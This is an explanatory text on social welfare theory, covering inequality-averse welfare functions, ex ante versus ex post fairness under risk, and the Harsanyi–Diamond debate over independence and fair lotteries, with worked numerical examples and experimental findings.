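The best-known concave functions form a family with a single parameter, ρ (rho), which is zero or positive:

W = (u₁^(1−ρ) + u₂^(1−ρ) + … + uₙ^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ).

At ρ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so we use the sum of the logarithms of the utilities instead. A small gain to someone with utility u has weight u^(−ρ), so a larger ρ means more concern for people who are badly off. Economists call the family *isoelastic* because a 1% rise in someone's utility always lowers the weight on their further gains by about ρ%.

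*On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970) compares income distributions using an explicit parameter for inequality aversion. It also defines the "equally distributed equivalent", the income that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. We can define the same equivalent for utilities. If Ann and Bob have utilities (14, 6), a plain sum gives an equivalent of 10 each. If an inequality-averse objective gives 9 instead, society would give up as much as a tenth of average utility to eliminate the inequality.

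The table shows how ρ changes the weight on a small gain to someone with half as much utility as another person, the equal utility level that is as good as (14, 6), and the best division of an income of 200 when Ann gets twice as much utility as Bob from any income.

| ρ | What society maximises | Relative weight on the worse-off person's gain | Equivalent of (14, 6) | Ann's and Bob's incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
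| 0 | sum of utilities | 1 | 10 | 160 and 40 |
| ½ | sum of square roots | 1.41 | 9.58 | 123 and 77 |
| 1 | product of utilities | 2 | 9.17 | 100 and 100 |
| 2 | minus the sum of 1/u | 4 | 8.40 | 77 and 123 |
| no limit | utility of the worst-off | no limit | 6 | 40 and 160 |

The product appears at ρ = 1 because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Maximin appears as ρ grows without limit, because the lowest utility then dominates the sum. (If two societies have equally badly off worst-off members, a very large ρ decides between them by the next-worst-off. Economists call this refinement of maximin *leximin*.)

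As the last column shows, a mildly concave function doesn't satisfy Sen's axiom. With square roots, Bob gets less income than Ann, even though he is worse off at every income level. In this case, society's objective must be at least as egalitarian as the product to satisfy the 1974 axiom, and more egalitarian to satisfy the 1973 axiom. At the other extreme, Sen shared Harsanyi's doubts about letting the worst-off person's interests prevail in a very large society.

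An explicit parameter also forces consistency. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives three distributions that casual judgment can rank in a circle. We might prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because someone gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. Any fixed ρ breaks the circle. At ρ = ½ the order is (5, 9), (6, 7), (6, 6), so we give up the preference for (6, 6) over (5, 9). At ρ = 5 the order is (6, 7), (6, 6), (5, 9), so we give up the preference for (5, 9) over (6, 7).

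The family requires more information than comparable levels and differences of utility. At ρ = 2, society prefers (9, 9) to (14, 6), whose equivalent is 8.4. If we add 10 to every utility, the choice is between (19, 19) and (24, 16), whose equivalent is 19.2, so society prefers the unequal distribution. Only the zero point has changed, and it is arbitrary for a vNM utility. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore say what a utility of zero means, perhaps a life not worth living or the situation if people fail to agree. Sen's rank weights, if we apply them to utilities, avoid this problem. Twice the lower utility plus the higher one gives 27 for (9, 9) and 26 for (14, 6), and adding 10 to every utility raises both scores by 30.

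### Averaging social welfare or averaging utilities

So far the utilities have been certain. Under risk, "maximise the sum of square roots" is ambiguous, because society can take the expectation in two places. It can work out the sum of square roots for each outcome and then average those sums, or it can average each person's utilities across outcomes and then add up the square roots of those averages. The order makes no difference with a plain sum, but it does with a concave function such as the square root.

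Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish an *ex post* criterion of social welfare, which corresponds to the first method, from an *ex ante* criterion, which, like the second method, respects individual preferences over prospects. Here are the scores for A (fixed inequality), B (coin flip), C (shared fate) and D (equal share), along with those from Sen's rank weights applied to utilities.

| Prospect | Square roots, averaging social welfare | Square roots, averaging utilities | Rank weights, averaging social welfare | Rank weights, averaging utilities |
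|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If society adds the square roots of Ann's and Bob's utilities in each outcome and then takes the expectation, D scores 1.41 and B scores 1, although Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them. This violates ex ante Pareto. Society can also prefer an option that both of them consider worse. Giving each of them 0.3 for certain scores 1.10, so society prefers it to B, but Ann and Bob both prefer B because it gives each an expected utility of ½.

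When society averages utilities, it respects such preferences but ranks B above A. This violates independence, since we saw earlier that independence and anonymity together make A and B equally good.

The coin flip B is then better than either of its possible outcomes, so society gains just by randomising. Peitler (2023) argues in *Rational Bargaining* that randomising should never make anyone who follows a rational rule strictly better or worse off. The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 violates this condition. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the status quo, and the product of expected utilities is 0 for A and ¼ for B. Peitler and Schlag therefore note that no social preference satisfying the rationality postulates can produce Nash's solution.

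An ex post egalitarian most wants to rank C above B, but neither of the square-root columns does. A sum of separate terms can't, because it takes no account of whether Ann's good luck coincides with Bob's. The rank weights can, because the weight on Ann's utility depends on whether Bob's is higher. This is a practical reason to share Sen's doubts about separate terms. The rank weights still face the conflict, though, because they violate ex ante Pareto when society averages social welfare (C against B) and independence when it averages utilities (B against A).

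No way of handling risk lets a concave function satisfy both requirements, because the earlier argument about A, B and D extends to every such function. Let F be any strictly concave function of people's vNM utilities that increases with each of them, and suppose society ranks riskless outcomes by F. Let y be the outcome we get from an outcome x by taking a little utility from Ann and giving Bob just enough to leave F unchanged. Let z be a riskless outcome that gives each person the average of their utilities in x and y.

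1. Since F is strictly concave, F(z) is greater than the average of F(x) and F(y). These two are equal, so z is better than x.
2. By independence, a fair coin flip between x and y is as good as x, because x and y are equally good.
3. Each person's expected utility from the flip is the same as their utility in z. By ex ante Pareto, the flip is as good as z.
4. By transitivity, z is as good as x, which contradicts the first step.

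The argument doesn't assume anonymity or any particular way of scoring prospects. Averaging social welfare gives the flip the value of x, as independence requires, and averaging utilities gives it the value of z, as ex ante Pareto requires. Because x and z differ in value, no way of scoring the flip can meet both requirements.

The contradiction requires only one pair of equally good outcomes whose midpoint is better. Strict concavity guarantees such a pair, but concavity alone may not. For example, √(u₁ + u₂) is concave but ranks riskless outcomes exactly as the plain sum does, so it expresses no concern for equality and no contradiction arises. The rank weights aren't strictly concave either, but the argument still applies to them with x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), because they rank (½, ½) higher than both.

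Compromises between the two methods tend to violate both requirements. For instance, averaging the two rank-weight columns gives A a score of 1, B 1.25 and C 1.5, which is the order Fleurbaey considers intuitive. But society then prefers C to B although Ann and Bob are indifferent between them, and B to A although independence implies that they are equally good.

### Myerson's timing effect

The two methods also correspond to judging before and after the toss. Suppose Ann and Bob face the coin flip B, and society can replace it with 0.3 each for certain. Before the toss, each has an expected utility of ½, so society keeps the flip. After the toss, one person has 1 and the other has 0, however the coin landed. The square roots of these utilities sum to 1, compared with 1.10 for 0.3 each, so society now prefers 0.3 each. A society that applies the same function to the utilities people can expect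 at the time will therefore change its mind, and can predict in advance that it will.

*A Story of Consistency* (2023) derives both the sum and maximin from axioms. It considers a condition that rules out such reversals: if society would choose an option whichever way a coin lands, it should also choose that option before the toss. The plain sum satisfies this condition because the expected sum of utilities equals the sum of expected utilities.

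The economist Roger Myerson studied the general problem in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). There, a social choice function picks one combination of utilities from a set of feasible ones. Suppose chance will decide which of two such sets society faces. Society can wait and choose from the set that arises, or it can adopt a plan in advance for each case.

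For example, Ann and Bob share a pump that supplies six units of water. In a dry spring, each unit gives Ann 1 unit of utility or Bob ½, because of what they have planted. In a wet spring, each unit gives Ann ½ or Bob 1. The two kinds of spring are equally likely. The table compares three rules. The "equal levels" rule picks the highest utilities at which Ann and Bob are equally well off.

| Rule | Choice in a dry spring | Choice in a wet spring | Expected utilities if society waits | Expected utilities if society plans |
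|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Sum of square roots | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2½, 2½) | (3, 3) |
| Equal levels | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

In the last column, each rule applies to expected utilities. The best plan under every rule is to give all the water to whoever gets more from it, so Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 3. An egalitarian therefore has no objection in advance. But when a dry spring comes, Ann is due to get all six units of water and Bob none. A society that judges again at that point will want to break the plan and give Bob two units under the square-root rule, or four under equal levels.

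A society that averages social welfare over outcomes avoids this reversal. Under the square-root rule, it chooses (4, 1) and (1, 4) whether it decides early or late. But Ann and Bob then each expect 2½, when they could both expect 3.

Myerson's first theorem assumes *linearity*, meaning that the utilities people expect from planning equal the average of those they would get if society waited. Linearity and Pareto optimality together imply that society maximises a possibly weighted sum of utilities. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, calls linearity "time independence".

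The second theorem weakens linearity to *concavity*, which requires only that nobody expects to lose if society plans ahead instead of waiting. It also assumes that removing options society would not have chosen leaves its choice unchanged. Along with Pareto optimality, these conditions allow only two kinds of rule, utilitarian rules and egalitarian rules that equalise utilities, on scales that may differ between people.

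This rules out everything in between, including the sum of square roots. A variant of the example shows how a compromise can do worse than either extreme. A wet spring now brings ten units of water, each worth 1 unit of utility to either person. If society waits, the square-root rule gives (4, 1) in a dry spring and (5, 5) in a wet one, so Ann expects 4½ and Bob expects 3. If society plans, the rule gives Ann all the water in a dry spring and Bob eight of the ten units in a wet one, so each expects 4. Ann does better if society waits and Bob does better if it plans, so they will disagree about when to decide, even if they both accept the rule. Under equal levels, each expects 3½ from waiting and 4 from planning, so both want to plan.

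Later work extends the argument to cases where we can't compare utilities between people. Nash derived his bargaining solution from four axioms. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* replaces one of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a weak form of linearity and derives relative utilitarianism, with everyone's utility set to zero at the status quo. Pivato reaches the same rule by imagining people who must choose one bargaining rule for a long random sequence of future disputes, with an equal chance of taking each role in each dispute. They prefer the plain sum to any other rule if they can compare utilities, and the relative version if the rule mustn't depend on how anyone scales their utility.

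## Does the independence axiom bind social choices?

A society that adds up a concave function of people's expected utilities respects their preferences over prospects, but it ranks B (coin flip) above A (fixed inequality) and so violates independence. Some egalitarians see nothing wrong with this, because they think independence applies to Ann's choices about her own life but not to a society's choices on behalf of several people.

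### Diamond's argument

This view goes back to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. His argument runs as follows:

1. By anonymity, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good.
2. B is better than A, because B gives Bob a chance of the good and A gives him none.
3. As we saw earlier, independence and the first claim together make A and B equally good.

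Anyone who accepts the first two claims must therefore let society violate independence. Diamond was willing to keep the axiom for individuals because he thought a person could reasonably care only about the final result, whereas society also has an interest in the process of choice.

The two cases might differ in whether it matters what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. In Ann's coin flips between a bicycle, a book and an umbrella, heads and tails can't both happen, so if the coin lands heads, the umbrella she would have won on tails doesn't make the bicycle any better. But if the coin in B lands heads, so that Bob gets nothing, it still seems to matter that he would have got the good on tails, because that is what makes his treatment fair. If so, what would have happened on tails affects how good things are on heads, which independence excludes.

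Diamond's example is also a problem for a much weaker principle, *state dominance*. As *Fairness and risk attitudes* defines it, state dominance requires that one prospect is at least as good overall as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. A and B give the same outcome on heads and equally good outcomes on tails, so state dominance implies that they are equally good. Mongin and Pivato point out that decision theorists find this principle compelling and that many alternatives to expected utility theory include it. Replacing expected utility theory with a more permissive theory will therefore often fail to justify Diamond's preference.

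People often think that a lottery is the right way to allocate something indivisible. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of a seaman called Holmes, who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, which he called "the fairest mode". Epstein and Segal add that a lottery leaves less room for corruption and prejudice, and saves officials from "playing God" when lives are at stake.

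These further reasons don't threaten independence. If a lottery prevents bribery, it changes the outcomes, and expected utility theory can take account of that. The threat comes only from the claim that a fair chance has value even when the official is incorruptible and the final distribution is no better.

Sen discussed Diamond's example in 1970. Mongin and Pivato note that he was critical at first, because the argument assumes that levels of utility are comparable, while adding utilities requires only that differences be comparable. In his exchange with Harsanyi a few years later, he used the example without this reservation.

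### Harsanyi's defence of the axiom

Harsanyi replied to Diamond and Sen in a 1975 paper whose subtitle asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", by which he meant maximising expected utility. He answered that they do not. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) went further and called the Bayesian postulates "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

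Harsanyi conceded that some of the axioms other theorists had used to derive expected utility were not very intuitive. But he thought that, besides the basic laws of probability, the derivation needs only the sure-thing principle and a postulate he called probabilistic equivalence. The latter requires us to be indifferent between two lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, whatever device produces them. He regarded both postulates as compelling for "serious policy decisions".

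An official choosing between A and B can apply the sure-thing principle. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the good under either option. If it lands tails, B gives the good to Bob instead of Ann, which is no better. The official already knows that she will see no advantage in B once the coin has landed, so the principle implies that she should not prefer B beforehand.

Diamond can answer that B's advantage never depended on who ends up with the good. Sen's reply was similar. According to Mongin and Pivato, he accepted that society should be rational but objected that Harsanyi was begging the question of what rationality requires. Diamond's example tests whether rationality requires independence, so we can't dismiss the example by assuming that it does.

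Harsanyi's argument works against someone who exempts society from the axiom merely because a society isn't a person. It works less well against Diamond, who argues for the exemption on the grounds that fair chances matter. To decide between them, we need to know how a theory that gives weight to fair chances would work and what we would have to give up to accept it.

### A social welfare function that values fair chances

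Epstein and Segal built such a theory. They keep expected utility for individuals, along with strong Pareto and continuity, and replace society's independence axiom with two others:

- *Randomisation preference*: if society is indifferent between two prospects, but someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second, then a fair coin flip between them is better than either.
- *Mixture symmetry*: if society is indifferent between two prospects, then a lottery that gives the first with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α is as good as the lottery with these probabilities reversed.

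The first axiom generalises Diamond's preference for B over A. The second implies that giving Ann a one-third chance of the good and Bob a two-thirds chance is as good as the reverse. Epstein and Segal argue that a society indifferent between two prospects has judged that the competing claims balance, so favouring either lottery would contradict that judgment.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when society ranks prospects by a *quadratic* function of people's expected utilities. The function must increase with each person's expected utility, and it must rank the midpoint of two different but equally good distributions above both of them. The simplest example that treats Ann and Bob alike is

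W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are their expected utilities, neither of them negative, and λ is at least 0 but less than 1. A scores λ and B scores (1 + λ)/2, which is always higher. At λ = ½, for instance, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.75.

As probability shifts from one prospect to another that is equally good, the value of a quadratic function traces a parabola. Since its two ends are equally high, the parabola is symmetrical about the middle, which gives mixture symmetry, and it peaks there, which gives the preference for a fair coin. The sum of square roots lacks this symmetry. It ranks (9, 0) and (4, 1) as equally good, since both score 3, but a lottery that gives (9, 0) with probability ¾ and (4, 1) otherwise scores 3.28, and swapping the two probabilities lowers the score to 3.16.

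Up to a constant factor, W is also the square of average expected utility minus K times the variance of expected utility between people. For two people, K = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). As λ approaches 1, the variance term disappears and society ranks prospects by the sum of expected utilities. At λ = 0, W is twice the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Like the isoelastic family, W requires a meaningful zero point for utility.

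The same formula favours equality when nothing is uncertain. At λ = ½, the equal outcome (10, 10) scores 300 and (14, 6) scores 284. So a society that accepts Diamond's intuition about lotteries and the other axioms also values equality of utility in general.

However, extending mixture symmetry to three equally good prospects would deprive fair chances of their value. Under the extended axiom, swapping the probabilities of the first two prospects makes no difference, whatever chance the third has. If the second and third prospects are the same, every lottery between the first and the second is then equally good. Epstein and Segal reject the extension because the third prospect destroys the symmetry between the other two. Someone who finds both versions equally plausible will have less confidence in their theorem.

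The theory also doesn't give egalitarians everything they might want. Because it uses only expected utilities, it gives B, C (shared fate) and D (equal share) the same score. Fudenberg and Levine (2010) reach a general version of this result in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*. They extend economic models of fairness from outcomes that are certain to lotteries, using the two methods we compared earlier. Averaging social welfare cannot account for ex ante fairness, while averaging utilities can, but it violates both independence and ex post fairness.

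### Paying for a fair chance

Let B* be a version of B in which the winner gets 0.9 instead of 1, perhaps because the draw uses up part of the prize. Ann and Bob then each have an expected utility of 0.45. The square roots of these utilities sum to 1.34, compared with 1 for A, so a society that uses this rule prefers B*.

If the coin lands heads, B* gives (0.9, 0), which is worse than (1, 0) because Ann has less and Bob has no more. If it lands tails, B* gives (0, 0.9), which is worse than (0, 1), and by anonymity (0, 1) is as good as (1, 0). So society has chosen B* even though it is certain to rank the result below the result of A, however the coin lands.

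Under the square roots, the flip remains better than A even with much larger losses, as long as the winner gets more than 0.5. Under the quadratic function with λ = ½, the winner has to get more than about 0.82. Any continuous rule that ranks B strictly above A will still do so after a small enough reduction in the prize.

A similar conflict arises without any waste. Mongin and Pivato take an example from *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), by the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One prospect gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob a utility of 1 for certain. The other is a fair coin flip that gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. An ex ante egalitarian prefers the flip, because expected utilities of 2 and 2 are more equal than 3 and 1. But whichever way the coin lands, the outcome is less equal than 3 and 1. Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post approach and say policymakers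 should focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

Diamond's defenders can accept that fairness in B* shrinks the prize by 0.1, because it gives Bob a chance he would otherwise not have had. They can say that comparing outcomes is misleading because it counts only final utilities. This reply is harder to defend in Adler and Sanchirico's example, where the rule sacrifices equality of results for equality of chances, and someone who cares about both needs a way to weigh them.

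### Flipping the coin again

Suppose society chooses B and the coin lands heads. Ann is due to get the good but doesn't have it yet. Society can now give it to her, which yields (1, 0) for certain, or flip again. This is the original choice between A and B, so a society that applies the same rule will flip again. The same thing happens after every later flip. If each flip shrinks the good by a tenth, less than half of it is left after seven flips.

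Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the best-known reply. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She prefers a coin flip to giving the treat to either child outright. After Abby wins the flip, Ben points out that, by his mother's own preferences, another flip would be better than giving Abby the treat, but his mother tells him he has had his chance.

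Her answer is sensible. It is also consistent, since she planned to give the treat to the winner and does so. The charge of inconsistency assumes that after the flip she must choose as if it had never taken place. Decision theorists call this assumption *consequentialism*, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers give the word. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's description of it as a dynamic version of "the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Independence requires the mother to evaluate heads without regard to tails before the flip, and consequentialism requires her to do the same afterwards. If she has good reason to reject independence, she can therefore reject consequentialism for the same reason.

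Epstein and Segal turn this reply into a rule. After heads, society evaluates each option as part of the original lottery, including what would have happened on tails. Giving Ann the good completes the original plan, under which each person had a ½ chance. Flipping again after heads would give Ann an overall chance of only ¼ and Bob ¾. If society scores each plan by adding the square roots of the two chances, the first plan scores 1.41 and the second 1.37, so society keeps the result of the first flip.

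One of their numerical examples shows a drawback of this consistency. A treatment would give either Ann or Bob good health, worth 10 units of utility, but only one of them can get it. There are also two units of money to distribute, and each person would get 2 units of utility from one unit of money or 3 from both. Society maximises the product of expected utilities. Its best plan is to flip a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money, for an expected utility of 7 each.

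Suppose Ann wins the treatment. If society chose afresh, it would give Bob all the money, because utilities of 10 and 3 have a larger product than 12 and 2. To keep to the plan, it must instead maximise u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where u₁ is Ann's utility and u₂ is Bob's. The added terms heavily favour Ann. Bob has lost his health, and society must refuse to compensate him with money because he had his chance. Many egalitarians will find this harder to accept than the mother's refusal to flip again.

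The reply also requires society to decide which past chances count. Harsanyi had anticipated something like this in 1975. He argued that even if randomness did make choices fairer, life already contains plenty of it, because people's inborn talents and the accidents they meet with are matters of chance. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Broome (1984), in *Uncertainty and fairness*, also gives examples in which accidents of life have already provided the randomness.

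One of Harsanyi's examples is a policy of reallocating people's genes at random, which few people would think an improvement. Epstein and Segal agree. Under their updating rule, if everyone had an equal chance before birth, a second lottery would only disturb the equality, just like a second flip for the treat. They add that Harsanyi's own theory gives the less intuitive answer, because a utilitarian would be indifferent to the reallocation. A utilitarian would also be indifferent to a costless operation that forces a randomly chosen healthy person to exchange organs with a sick one. Epstein and Segal's rule can treat the exchange as a loss, because the sick person has already had an equal chance of good health.

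But their answer makes Diamond's own example less clear. Suppose the army needs one of two people who differ only in eye colour. A rule of always drafting the green-eyed person seems unfair, but before birth each person had an equal chance of having green eyes, and so of being drafted. Under Epstein and Segal's axioms, a lottery is preferred only if society is indifferent about which person to draft. Their theory doesn't settle when that is so, because it leaves open both the time from which society starts counting chances and the weights that people have at that time. If society starts counting before birth, A may already be fair to Bob, because he might have been in Ann's position.

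One can resist this conclusion by treating lotteries over who one is differently from lotteries over what happens to people. Mongin and Pivato cite work by the economist Simon Grant and colleagues that draws this distinction. If the two kinds of lottery need not satisfy the same axioms, an equal chance of having been someone else is no substitute for an equal chance of the good. This defense of Diamond's judgment requires an argument for why the difference matters morally.

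### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome offered a way to keep both independence and the preference for B. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he considered when fairness requires a lottery and argued that a utilitarian account of this is inadequate. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount of the good, however small. Fairness in this sense differs from welfare, since destroying the only available kidney would treat two patients equally but help neither. A lottery gives both patients an equal chance and still lets one have the kidney.

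If unfair treatment is bad, we should include it in our description of the outcome. Under A, Bob goes without the good and nobody considers his claim. Under B, if the coin lands heads, Bob goes without it after a fair draw. These are different outcomes, so the first can be worse than the second. Replacing one with the other then no longer leaves the prospect as good as before, so Diamond's example no longer violates independence.

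Suppose that unfair treatment lowers Bob's utility by 0.2. A then gives (1, −0.2), with a sum of 0.8, while B gives a sum of 1 whichever way the coin lands. Even Harsanyi's plain sum now ranks B above A. It also ranks B* above A, by 0.9 to 0.8, but this time the outcomes of B* are better than A's. There is also no reason to flip the coin again, because Bob has already had a fair draw.

Broome's approach avoids the two problems we found in ex ante theories, but critics object that it makes independence empty. In our standard violation of the axiom, Ann prefers a bicycle to a book but reverses her preference when each is offered with an even chance of getting an umbrella instead. On Broome's approach, she could reply that a bicycle she got when she might have got an umbrella is a different outcome from a bicycle she was sure to get. If we allow every such distinction, no pattern of choice violates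 independence.

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome answers that we may distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Being treated unfairly is such a difference, but having narrowly missed out on an umbrella usually isn't. This restores content to the axiom. But we now have to decide whether a fair chance matters before we can tell whether Diamond's preference violates independence, so Harsanyi can't use independence to show that fair chances don't matter.

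*Fairness and risk attitudes* raises the more technical difficulty that, if we redescribe the outcomes, some of the prospects the theorem needs may be contradictory. To measure the utility of an outcome, we compare having it for certain with various gambles. But "Bob loses after a fair draw" can't be a certain outcome of a choice we have yet to make, because a draw that Bob is certain to lose isn't fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defended Harsanyi's use of unusual prospects by saying that ethical theory can consider anything logically possible, but that defence doesn't cover contradictions.

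The calculation above counted unfairness as a loss to Bob. If unfairness instead makes society worse without making anyone worse off, social preferences no longer depend only on individual preferences, and we have kept independence by giving up the individualism postulate.

Broome and Machina would often recommend the same choices, since both let a past draw affect what society should do now. Their theories differ when unfair treatment isn't an issue. If (14, 6) and (10, 10) already include any harm from unfairness, the plain sum still ranks them equally, while Epstein and Segal's function ranks the equal outcome higher. Broome's redescription lets Harsanyi's framework account for fair procedures, but someone who values equality of utility itself still has to give up one of the premises.

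### Experiments on fair chances

Diamond's second claim, that B is better than A, rests on an intuition. Economists have tested how widely people share it and whether they stand by it after the draw. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports a series of experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, a computer had already divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, often unevenly, and the participant divided ten more. The family with the winning ticket received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly.

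Most participants began by equalising the families' overall chances. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, they gave two of their own ten tickets to A and eight to B. In some rounds the researchers then announced that the winning ticket was one of the participant's ten, without revealing which, and let the participant reallocate them. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so A's chance was now 20% and B's was 80%. Many participants switched to five tickets each.

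This was the most common pattern in the four main versions of the experiment, making up 44.3% of the paired decisions. Participants equalised the overall chances at first and then kept to that division, as Machina's mother would, in only 17.2%. The reversal undoes the original equality. If the computer gives all its tickets to A and the participant gives all of theirs to B, each family has a 50% chance. If the participant later splits their own tickets evenly, A's overall chance is 75%, because A wins whenever a computer ticket wins and half the time otherwise.

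Like a society that chooses B* over A, participants were also willing to make a sacrifice for fairness. In one version, the researchers offered to raise the prize if the participant gave all ten tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of the tasks, and an extra $5 in 47%. By turning down the $5, they accepted a prize of $10 instead of $15 to keep the chances they had chosen, even though exactly one family would win either way.

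Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people who reverse their choices see this as a mistake they would like to avoid. They let 72 participants, who had already had opportunities to revise their choices, decide in advance whether to give up later opportunities. Participants chose to commit themselves 40.6% of the time and to stay flexible 30.2% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. But those who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an even split, and so most needed commitment, chose it only 17% of the time and chose flexibility more than half the time. Those who had never revised chose commitment more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering their choices twice.

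In another version, 46 participants had to state before the draw what they would want if one of their own tickets won. Even then, 57% of the plans called for an even split, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common fairness rule is to treat the families equally at the moment of acting, whatever this does to their overall chances. They leave open whether people who follow this rule overlook its effect on overall chances or see the effect and don't think it matters, though their evidence suggests that the second explains at least part of the pattern. When asked to explain their revisions, several participants wrote that they had used the same reasoning as before.

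Earlier experiments also found that people care about both chances and results. In *Dictating the Risk* (2013), Michelle Brock, Andreas Lange and Erkut Ozbay had participants share money or chances of getting money with another person. Neither a purely ex ante nor a purely ex post theory could explain what they gave. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues studied attitudes to risk-taking in the same year. Andreoni and colleagues report that this study found people especially reluctant to accept unequal results that come from luck instead of choice.

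The same reversal may occur in politics, as in Andreoni and colleagues' example of health insurance. Before anyone falls ill, it may seem fair enough that everyone can buy insurance at a reasonable price. Once some uninsured people are ill, it seems unfair that they can't afford cover, and voters may want to forbid insurers from charging them more. But people who expect this have less reason to buy insurance while they are healthy.

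These findings cannot establish whether social choices must satisfy independence, since many people can make the same mistake. Andreoni and colleagues say that they study the criteria people use, not the criteria they ought to use. Their participants were also students with no stake in the result, and few described themselves as strongly conservative. But the evidence can test an argument that appeals to common intuition. Diamond's preference for a fair chance is common, but most people who share it then do what Ben asked of his mother. If their intuitions count in favour of the first flip, a defender of Machina's reply has to explain why they don't also count in favour of the second. A more direct test would explain the conflict to participants and ask which of their judgments they would give up.

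## The individualism postulate and what giving it up costs

An egalitarian can accept independence and still avoid the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem by giving up ex ante Pareto. Society will then sometimes reject a prospect that all its members prefer. Harsanyi told egalitarians to do this, but warned them about the drawbacks.

### What individualism can mean

Harsanyi defended ex ante Pareto in 1955 as an expression of individualism in ethics, and by 1975 he was calling it the individualism postulate. The name suggests that anyone who rejects the condition must care about something other than individuals. That doesn't follow, because "individualism" could refer to at least three requirements:

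- *Welfarism*: how good an outcome is depends only on how well off each person is in it.
- *Outcome Pareto*: society respects unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: society respects unanimous preferences between prospects too.

Welfarism already excludes any interests of the state that are separate from those of its citizens. Outcome Pareto adds that a gain for one person is an improvement if it makes nobody worse off. A society that ranks (10, 10) above (10, 50) for the sake of equality is welfarist, but it violates outcome Pareto.

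Only ex ante Pareto conflicts with equality and independence. A society that maximises the expected sum of square roots meets the other two requirements and satisfies the rationality postulates. But although Ann and Bob are indifferent between D (equal share) and B (coin flip), this society ranks D higher because B is certain to leave one of them with nothing. That reason concerns an individual, whoever would lose the toss.

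Mongin and Pivato explain that the two Pareto conditions differ in timing. Before the toss, Ann and Bob are both indifferent between B and D. After it, one prefers B and the other prefers D, so they have no unanimous preference to respect.

### Harsanyi's advice and his warning

The advice to give up individualism comes from Harsanyi's *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1974), which he published the following year as a reply to Diamond and Sen. The premises of his theorem imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, so anyone who finds that sum not egalitarian enough must reject a premise. Harsanyi thought that no one making serious policy decisions could reject the rationality postulates, which leaves only individualism to reject. He added that rejecting it would in many cases amount to putting egalitarian considerations ahead of humanitarian ones.

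We can understand this warning in two ways. One reading draws on *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975), where Harsanyi objects that Rawls's theory would make us discriminate against the "legitimate human needs" of people who are fortunate, for example in their health or talent. On this reading, a humanitarian helps whoever would benefit most, while an egalitarian sometimes helps someone else.

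Suppose a treatment could raise either Ann's utility from 10 to 14 or Bob's from 6 to 9.5. A plain sum of utilities favours Ann, whose gain is larger, while a sum of their square roots favours Bob, who is worse off. Many people would call helping Bob the more humanitarian choice, and it is hard to see why it would be less humane. The warning has more force against maximin, which would help Bob even if his gain were tiny and Ann's enormous, but an egalitarian need not accept maximin.

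On the other reading, the warning is that an egalitarian society will choose options that everyone in it considers worse for themselves. The sum of square roots does have this fault. Suppose society must choose between C (shared fate), in which Ann and Bob both get 1 or both get 0 with equal probability, and a certain 0.3 for each. They both prefer C, which gives each an expected utility of ½. But C scores 1 and the certain option scores 1.10, so society chooses the certain option. Ann and Bob would be equally well off under either option, so this choice makes both of them worse off in expectation without gaining any equality.

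Refusing B is different, because replacing it with 0.3 for each protects the loser of the toss from ending up with nothing while the other person has everything. An egalitarian who wants to answer Harsanyi therefore needs a rule that overrides unanimous preferences only when following them could produce inequality.

### The expected equally distributed equivalent

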